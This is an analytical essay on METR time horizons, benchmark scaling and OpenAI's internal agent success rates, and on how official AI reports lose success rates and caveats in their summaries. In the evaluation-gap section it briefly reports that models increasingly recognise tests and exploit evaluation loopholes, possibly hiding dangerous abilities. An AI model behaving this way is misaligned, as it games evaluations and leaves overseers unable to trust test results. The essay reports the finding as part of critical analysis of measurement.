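Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes on the original tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In the January note, METR's researcher says they have "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A news story or minister's speech that gives the horizon to the minute therefore implies precision that the estimate doesn't have. The researcher also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

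Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, using less robust data. The trends were similarly exponential. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. At one doubling every seven months, that gap amounts to a lag of three to four years.

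The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so it may not work at all in some fields. METR found little connection between human time and AI difficulty in video understanding. OpenAI found no connection between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them, although price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. The January note does not explain this. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a finding by Mertens and colleagues that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

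Even within software, the suite covers only some kinds of task. METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but future models might manage in one or two years. It also needs tasks that a program can score, and developers can train models on such tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies use in training, which is hard, according to the note. When METR scored AI work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

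A horizon of four hours does not mean that people can hand a model every task shorter than four hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost none of them could contain mistakes. If 2% were impossible because of faulty instructions or scoring, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

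Very long horizons are hard to interpret because every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human, so it concludes in the note that "there is no right answer". Combining short tasks doesn't make a long one, since METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The International Report's projection of tasks "lasting several days" by 2030 is already near the limit of what METR has defined, because no task in the revised suite is longer than 30 hours.

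An AI that could do anything a person can would arguably have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon's growth would at some point have to become faster than exponential. The AI Futures model, a forecast of when AI will automate programming, includes a parameter for how quickly that happens. According to the January note, changing this parameter can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

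The note still endorses the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months and the extrapolated date of 2030 for a one-month horizon.

### What other statisticians found

Nguyen and Fithian accept METR's data but question the curve METR fits to them. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models, and used the models' results to determine its shape. The curve was nearly straight except for a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. To check that they were not just fitting noise, they predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their predictions were better than those of their baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and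 some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons on METR's chart, and closer to them than the pair's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show how much more capable models have become more reliably than it shows how many hours of work that amounts to. However, the chart appeals to policymakers because it measures ability in hours.

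Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months on the revised tasks, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. It then compared four growth curves, one exponential, two accelerating and one that levels off, and found that all four fit the past about equally well. The exponential curve reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in September 2028, the accelerating curves reach it in November 2027 or January 2028, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. A METR researcher replied that the alternatives to exponential growth would probably fit the data from 2019 onwards less well, but when the analyst added the older AI models, the fits were still too close to tell apart.

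The same reanalysis set off a dispute about 80% horizons. For one recent model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only five minutes for a task picked at random from those of the same length, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. The random task is the better guide for someone deciding what to delegate. However, a statistician who works with METR also used the random-task definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's, probably because the two analyses differ in how they treat tasks whose human times are estimates. Such a disagreement affects projected dates less than it affects estimates of the horizon itself. In the reanalysis, switching from the average task to the random one delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by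 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of growth. But the disagreement makes the starting point of the International Report's projection, 30 minutes at 80% success, uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

### When models reach the ceiling

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. With so few failures on long tasks, that end of the curve depends on assumptions and on the results for short tasks.

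METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results strictly improve. In one test, the researcher changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and moved the 50% point to a shorter task length.

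The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could in theory have trained on those tasks. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. A handful of research tasks accounted for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at that type of problem.

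Errors in the human times also affect the estimate more when a model's horizon is near the length of the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. It has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this had little effect on the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it lowered Opus 4.6's to about seven and a half hours, or to five hours and 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR stresses that these corrections are very uncertain, and most of the alternative estimates fall within its wide confidence intervals.

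Such corrections mainly affect the newest models, so they also reduce the slope. Two years of growth at one doubling every 89 days is 8.2 doublings. Cutting the last model's horizon from 12 hours to five hours and 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings and would lengthen the average doubling time to about 104 days. That is still much shorter than seven months, so the ceiling alone can't explain the recent acceleration.

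In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. It had added Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already suggested in April that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". A ceiling on what can be measured can also hide progress. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months, and did it better than people would have expected from their measured horizons.

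The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities relevant to AI research. It adds longer and open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgment than at programming. They failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

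These results show the models' level of ability but can't yet show how fast it is improving. When no model produces a useful evaluation, testers can't tell the models apart, just as they can't when every model gets full marks. The exponential trend was measured on tasks that a computer can score, and METR can't estimate a trend for this kind of judgment until some models start to succeed.

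## Benchmark scores: ceilings and the gap to real work

Unlike a time horizon, a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and its usable range is often narrower. Faulty questions can make a perfect score unattainable, and guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options earns about 25%. Within that range, scores rise unevenly even when ability grows at a constant rate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the pattern with an S-shaped curve:

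score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score rises as capability increases. When C equals D, the score is 50%. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low α, because each gain in capability lets a model answer only a few more questions.

Suppose that α is 4 and capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the best models. Scores in five successive years could then be 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would give 19% for the third year, far below the 50% above. Extending one through the middle three would give 130% for the fifth. The score rises by only nine points in that last year, although the models improve as much as in any other year.

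Bengio and colleagues report a forecast that gave FrontierMath scores even odds of reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, a surprisingly slow climb. At 0.55 units a year, it would require an α of about 0.54. If α were 1, the value Ho and colleagues assign to an older test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, the score would rise from 55% in 2027 to 86% in 2030. If α were 2, it would reach 97%. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or thought that the last questions were much harder than the rest. Either way, their forecast includes a judgment that extrapolating the trend would not.

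The first date is close: "by 2027" could mean in a few weeks or in about a year. The experts gave only even odds, so one score can't show whether they were well calibrated. The score must also come from the part of the test that the forecast covers. Ho and colleagues treat FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, as a separate benchmark, and Epoch AI now has another called *FrontierMath: Open problems*. A headline "FrontierMath score" can't be used to check the forecast unless the level is given.

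Bengio and colleagues write that trend extrapolations point to research-level science. A single benchmark can hardly support such a long extrapolation, because the tests with a long history are too easy for current models and the hard ones are new. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them so far.

### Joining many tests into one scale

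Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoid the ceiling by combining tests. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They then used a program to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced those scores, without using release dates or training compute.

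The units are arbitrary, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero and its α to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to newer data, in different units.

Because this scale has no maximum, a trend line through it can be extended. Ho and colleagues extended theirs by three years and got a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make that number meaningful, they compared their scores with METR's time horizons and found this relationship:

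H = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The projected time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The conversion magnifies small differences in capability. An extra 0.1 units makes the horizon 45% longer. Ho and colleagues give the three-year increase as 1.65 units in their text and 1.8 in a chart caption, a discrepancy that changes the horizon by a factor of 1.7. Putting 4.4 into their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks around the clock. Neither matches the figure of 17 weeks. The result is better understood as "months of work" than as a particular number of weeks.

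The interval is probably too narrow as well. Its top is 11.5 times its bottom, and uncertainty about the yearly growth rate alone would produce almost exactly that ratio. The interval therefore doesn't seem to allow for error in the conversion to hours or for a change in the trend. The conversion is fairly good for the models that Ho and colleagues could check. Capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. But a horizon of many weeks is far beyond anything METR had measured.

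Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and warn that it doesn't account for what drives the trend, so it could miss a slowdown. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. A single line through the whole period averages the slow years with the fast ones and can't show whether the cause of the speedup will last.

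The choice of benchmarks also affects whether an acceleration appears. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the result. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

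Even so, people already base large claims on the slope of such an index. The public evidence for METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the company's own version of the Epoch index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra works backward from the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers' own work would have to be. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which raises the required speedup of their work to between four and nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she settles on about ten, with wide uncertainty. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence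 within a year. An error in the index would affect every step of that calculation.

A combined score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in a picture. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring this unevenness directly. For a policymaker worried about one ability, such as hacking, the trend in that ability matters more than the average.

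### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests and in real use. One cause is contamination, where the training data includes test questions or their answers, so the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Another cause is that laboratory tasks are tidy and come with everything the model needs.

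Like errors in METR's task times, these problems distort a trend only if they affect some models more than others. Contamination can affect later models more, because a benchmark's questions tend to spread across the internet over time and become more likely to appear in training data. Progress then looks faster than it is. Unsolved problems avoid the simplest kind of contamination, because there is no answer to leak.

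Some errors can also make models look less capable than they are. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole usually raises a score, but a model that recognizes a test could behave differently in it, and dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### What happens on OpenAI's own research tasks

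Company records offer a way to measure the gap, because they cover work that people actually wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18 with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

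| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work, so no single time horizon describes how agents performed across all types. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

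An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), from September 6, gives some idea of how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The tasks outside a figure such as 25% are therefore not all failures, since an agent may have finished some of them with help. The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), on the news site TechRadar, loses this distinction by stating that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

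In the September post, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This does not establish a better result than 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition includes no success rate.

The rise between March and October does not measure capability alone. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. There is evidence that outside users changed what they submitted. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than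 eight hours. The table understates the improvement if OpenAI's researchers also moved on to harder tasks within each time range, and overstates it if they learned to pick tasks that agents handle well.

### Naam's factor of 33

To get his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR-style horizon at 80% success. He then divides that horizon by the 80% horizon he derives from the company's own data.

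He also gives a much larger ratio for OpenAI, 133, which compares the company's horizon with his estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading edge of AI on September 1. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's published percentages give a similar figure. If METR's curve passes through the two October results, each placed at the middle of its time range, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

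| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is rough, because two results are just enough to determine the curve and can't test whether it fits, and because both 80% horizons are much shorter than any task in the data. Still, it suggests why Naam finds such slow growth. He looks at 80% success, where the horizon barely moved, while the 50% horizon grew about as fast as benchmark trends would predict. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's tasks, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues had found similar growth at both success levels.

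Naam's factor of 33 also measures the gap from an extrapolation that grows faster than the official one. The International Report started from a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success and used a doubling time of seven months. If the starting point is the end of 2025, that gives a horizon of about 80 minutes by October 2026. This is roughly seven times Naam's 12 minutes, still a large gap but much smaller than a factor of 33.

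Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the Epoch index might not be the best measure. This is a serious problem for the exact ratio, because his benchmark horizons depend on converting index scores to hours. It matters less for his broader point, since OpenAI's low success rates don't depend on the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could help explain the factor of 133, which is measured against the leading edge of AI, but not the factor of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own benchmark results. Naam replies in part that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders can't check how its models do on internal work.

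The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible for any agent or person, because real requests can be unclear or depend on something broken. Such tasks sharply lower an 80% horizon. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, correcting for them would raise the October horizon in the table from 16 minutes to about 44. This correction is substantial, but it explains a factor of less than three.

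A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure task length could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers to the code, and in a check on its own code they took five to 18 times longer than the maintainers. OpenAI's time ranges are estimates of human effort. If they assume employees who know the code well, an hour in OpenAI's estimates could correspond to five to 18 hours on METR's scale. The factor of 33 would then shrink to between two and seven.

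## From the body of an official report to its summary

METR's papers contain most of the caveats about success rates, tidy tasks and human timings, and several of them reappear in the body of the International Report. Few appear in the summaries and press releases, which usually keep warnings that a trend may break but omit warnings that test results may not carry over to real work.

### One projection in three wordings

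The International Report's projection for 2030 goes back to Kwa and colleagues, whose abstract makes it conditional. "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks", they write, extrapolation of the trend predicts that AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The abstract only implies, with the word "extrapolation", that the trend must also continue.

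In section 1.3 of the International Report, Bengio and colleagues make the trend the explicit condition. If the length of task that AI completes with 80% success keeps doubling every seven months, AI systems "could" complete hours-long software projects by 2027–2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade. (Earlier in the section, the date for tasks of several hours is simply 2027.)

Three warnings about real work follow. A success rate of 80% is probably too low for many professional uses. Success falls as tasks get longer, so a rate high enough for production use may require further innovation. The test tasks also lack the complications of real projects, such as limited resources, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others, so the results may overstate progress. The second warning is the easiest to overlook. It implies that the trend could continue exactly as projected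 without producing systems that companies would let work unsupervised.

Section 1.3 opens with a shorter version in a box headed "Key information": if capabilities keep improving at today's pace, by 2030 AI systems "will be able to" handle clearly defined software tasks that take human engineers several days. The box keeps the date, the field of work and a condition, but omits the success rate and all three warnings.

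The most noticeable change, from "could" to "will be able to", is partly defensible, because if the measured task length keeps doubling every seven months, days-long tasks follow by arithmetic. The change in the condition is harder to defend. In the body, the condition is that one quantity, the task length at 80% success, keeps growing. In the box, it is that "capabilities" keep improving, and capabilities in general have no single rate of improvement. In METR's latest tests, for example, models were much weaker at judgment than at programming.

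The missing success rate matters more, because the date depends on it. In the technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues put the 2025 time horizon at 2.5 hours for 50% success and 20–30 minutes for 80%. Drawing METR's curve through 2.5 hours at 50% and 30 minutes at 80% gives approximate horizons for other success rates. If each horizon doubled every seven months from the end of 2025, they would reach three working days (24 hours) at different times.

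| Success rate | Time horizon at the end of 2025 | Reaches three working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 hours | late 2027 |
| 80% | 30 minutes | spring 2029 |
| 95% | 5 minutes | autumn 2030 |
| 98% | under 2 minutes | autumn 2031 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, because METR's tasks can't establish horizons at such high success rates. They may also be too optimistic, since OpenAI's internal figures suggest that horizons grow more slowly at higher success rates. Even so, they show how much the box's claim depends on the success rate, which the box leaves open. If the trend holds, the claim is comfortably true of an AI system that fails one time in five. It becomes true of a system that fails one time in 20 only near the end of 2030, and it is false of one that fails one time in 50.

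Bengio and colleagues do include one caveat in the box: projections for other fields are scarce, and progress may not generalize to fields that have less training data or where performance is hard to assess. This should keep readers from applying the projection to law or medicine, but it doesn't warn them against applying it to ordinary software work, as the body of the report does.

The executive summary contains no task lengths. It states that between now and 2030, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. It gives bottlenecks in data or energy as examples of what might cause a slowdown, and AI systems speeding up AI research as an example of what might cause an acceleration. Readers can't turn this into a false headline about a particular year, but they also can't check it afterward, because almost any outcome would fit.

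The executive summary omits the risk that companies will cut their spending, which is prominent in the body. Its passage on 2030 mentions money only once, in saying that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers, which suggests that spending will not fall.

### Half an hour or multiple hours

Statements about what AI can already do lose their success rates in the same way. In section 1.2, on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems reach only 50% success on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% only on much simpler tasks of 25 minutes. They conclude that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible" for now.

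On a page of key developments at the front, however, the Report states that AI agents can now "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The half hour is the 80% horizon, so "reliably" here means failing one attempt in five. In section 1.3, the Report describes an 80% success rate as too low for many professional settings.

The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), went further, stating that in 2025 leading systems became able to autonomously complete some software engineering tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". That claim is defensible at a 50% success rate, and "some" makes it hard to fault. But the press release gives no success rate, so journalists who compared it with the page of key developments would have found two figures for the same ability, one several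 times as large as the other.

They might also have drawn a wrong conclusion about the projection. The body of the Report projects tasks of several hours for 2027, at an 80% success rate. Anyone who compared that projection with the press release would think it had come true at least a year early, when only the success rate had changed.

The highlights in the press release include no outlook for 2030, so they didn't drop a condition. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, does include an outlook. It repeats the three outcomes from the executive summary almost word for word but leaves out the examples of causes. An official who reads only this page learns that the future is uncertain, but not to watch energy, data and the automation of AI research.

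The table compares what each text contains in its passage on 2030.

| | Body, section 1.3 | Key information box | Executive summary | Australian page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Days-long software projects | Multi-day software tasks | Slower, unchanged or faster progress | Slower, unchanged or faster progress |
| Verb | "could" | "will be able to" | "could" | "could" |
| Success rate | 80% | None | None | None |
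| Warnings about real work | Yes | Only about other fields | None | None |
| Causes of a slowdown | Data, energy, chips, investment | Technical limits, energy | Data, energy | None |
| Causes of a speedup | AI research by AI | AI research by AI | AI research by AI | None |

AI speeding up AI research is the break risk least often dropped, since it appears in every layer of the Report itself. The body gives mixed evidence for it. On a benchmark of research engineering, AI agents outperform humans on two-hour tasks but do worse on eight-hour ones. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes research slow, such as ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether an improvement has worked.

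A forecast in the same section suggests that the risk of a break depends on the trend itself. Skilled general forecasters gave an 8% probability to six years of AI progress happening in two, but 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. So if task lengths keep growing as projected, the trend becomes more likely to break upward. The condition "if this trend continues" therefore becomes less likely to hold the further ahead one projects, even if nothing disrupts the supply of chips or money.

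### Four scenarios for 2030

The Report's four scenarios, which come from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), give its fullest account of how progress could be slower or faster than the trend. Each scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, how that might come about, and what past technological developments it would resemble.

If progress stalls, AI systems can still do many tasks that take people hours, but they make things up and need detailed prompting and review. Progress could stall because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, investment drops, or no major new algorithms appear. The historical comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots. If progress only slows, AI systems become useful assistants. Developers keep scaling up, but shortages of hardware, data and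 energy hold them back, and investors see lower returns. This would resemble the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones.

In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems work like expert collaborators and complete many professional tasks that take people a month. This resembles Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. New algorithms and AI coding assistants add to the gains from scaling, much as new methods made DNA sequencing improve faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

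The name "progress continues" is a little misleading. METR's trend covers well-specified software tasks, whereas this scenario covers professional work in digital environments generally, including dealing with other people. The scenario also assumes that developers overcome current limitations, such as the inability of models to keep learning on the job. METR's trend could continue without any of that happening, so a policymaker who takes the scenario for a simple extrapolation would expect too much of the trend.

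Bengio and colleagues attach no probabilities to the four scenarios, which range from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance. The set is therefore weak as a forecast, but it is more useful for checking a plan. Unlike a single line on a chart, the scenarios expose the weakness of a policy that works only if progress continues at its current rate.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has a similar structure. It groups five scenarios under three trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate case for a complete stall. It treats adoption, effects on jobs and international cooperation as further uncertainties within those trajectories. This separates how capable AI will be from what people will do with it, two questions that a task-length projection tends to merge.

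### The eight-month figure in AISI's Trends Report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based mainly on the institute's own tests, unlike the International Report. It came out in December 2025 and covers two years of testing on more than 30 frontier systems. Its wording still changes between chapter and summary.

The executive summary states near the top that "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The word "performance" doesn't specify what is doubling. The summary also reports that models now complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A reader who applied the doubling to that score would expect 100% after eight months and an impossible 200% after sixteen.

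The next paragraph of the summary explains that the doubling refers to the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. Chapter 2 gives the success rate, 50%. The UK AI Security Institute followed METR's method but relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes a person. The phrase "some areas" therefore rests on one area that the institute measured this way. For other areas, the institute cites METR's work across several fields and notes that doubling times are similar, though they may not match exactly.

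Chapter 2 also describes the eight months "as an estimated upper bound". An upper bound on a doubling time means that the true figure is probably eight months or less, so progress is probably at least this fast. The executive summary and the press release both omit these words, which makes AI progress look slower than the chapter suggests. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives eightfold growth, while one of six months would give 16-fold growth.

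Readers could not work out the eight-month doubling time from the chapter's text alone, because it gives the start and end of the trend only roughly, as less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. Growth from exactly ten minutes to exactly one hour would imply a doubling time of almost 12 months. A doubling time of eight months implies roughly 13-fold growth over the period, for example from five minutes to 67, which is compatible with the chapter's figures.

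The appendix gives a possible reason for treating eight months as an upper bound. Some models from before 2025 had received updates by the time the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them, but the charts place them at their original release dates. If the updates improved these models, they look more capable than they were at release, which makes the trend look flatter than it was. AISI acknowledges that it may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement in places.

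It may also underestimate what models can do at their best, because it did not always build tailored software around them. In one experiment, two weeks of work on such software raised a leading model's score on cybersecurity tasks by nearly ten percentage points. As with METR's results, this error affects the trend only if it is larger for some models than for others.

The report gives a second upper bound of eight months, for how far openly released models lag behind closed ones on METR's tasks. A reader skimming for "eight months" and "upper bound" could easily attach the qualification to the wrong figure.

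The introduction includes a clear general caveat: "This report should not be read as a forecast." But earlier in the introduction, the UK AI Security Institute calls it plausible that the trend will lead, in the coming years, to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. The institute attaches no condition to this claim about the future and gives no reasons why the trend might break. It could have given such reasons for task length, as it does for the gap between open and closed models, where it cites factors including the compute and data that frontier training requires and whether developers keep releasing their models openly.

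The UK government's press release of December 18, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more careful on several of these points. It applies the eight-month figure to "the duration of some cyber tasks", which is narrower and more accurate than "performance in some areas". It states that the report is not a prediction about the future. It also states that the results come from controlled tests and not from real-world use, a caveat that the institute's executive summary lacks.

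The UK government's press release also keeps a success rate that the opening paragraphs of the executive summary omit. Those paragraphs say that the most advanced systems complete software tasks that would take an expert over an hour, and the press release adds that they do so "more than 40 per cent of the time". The summary gives this figure only in a list of milestones at the end. A press office can evidently preserve a caveat with a few extra words.

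The press release, however, gets another bound wrong. It says the first expert-level cybersecurity task that a model completed required "up to 10 years of experience", while the report says such tasks typically require more than ten. The press release also omits the 50% success rate behind the eight-month doubling time and the fact that eight months is an upper bound, so the figure looks like a central estimate. Soon afterwards, in April 2026, a British government letter used a doubling time of four months.

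### Month-long tasks and "soon"

The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* examines what AI would still need to automate most cognitive work. It takes METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks and, "extrapolating this trend", predicts that models will manage month-long tasks by 2030 "with 50% reliability".

This sentence includes the success rate but not the field of work, although the previous sentence mentions software engineering and the next paragraph calls for measuring how well the trend generalizes beyond it. The sentence has no "if", but "extrapolating this trend" partly serves the same purpose by showing where the number comes from.

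The projection of month-long tasks by 2030 and the International Report's projection of days-long tasks by the same year use the same trend but different success rates. With the International Report's starting points and a doubling time of seven months, the horizon at the start of 2030 is about 290 hours (more than a month and a half of work) at 50% success and 58 hours (about a week and a half) at 80%. A reader who saw the projections without their success rates would take the difference for a disagreement among experts.

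The post also gives unusually specific reasons why a long time horizon might not translate into useful work. Models still struggle with tasks whose results are hard to check, and they rarely produce original scientific insight. They also do surprisingly badly in realistic settings. For example, when Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, the business made no profit. The UK AI Security Institute's only warning about whether the trend itself will continue is that "new, unforeseen bottlenecks may emerge".

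The institute also discloses a bias in its evidence. It wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future, so it mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up current language models will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Its list of barriers may therefore be shorter than one from a more skeptical group.

The newest of these official projections comes from a 40-member scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025 and that Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The executive summary of the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study that found that the length of "certain software tasks" AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If this rate continues, AI agents "will soon" be able to do programming work that now takes people days or weeks.

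The condition and the field of work are there, but the success rate and the date are missing. "Soon" could therefore mean anything from less than a year to almost three years, even if the trend continues exactly as the panel describes. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours. Two weeks of work, or 80 hours, is 2.7 doublings away, which takes 11 months at a doubling time of four months and 19 months at seven. If the 80% horizon was five times shorter, as is typical, the wait becomes 20 to 35 months.

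The same summary mentions that AI remains limited in "executing complex or multi-step projects", but this caveat comes several paragraphs before the projection, and the summary doesn't connect the two. Readers have to notice for themselves that days or weeks of real programming are usually a complex, multi-step project.

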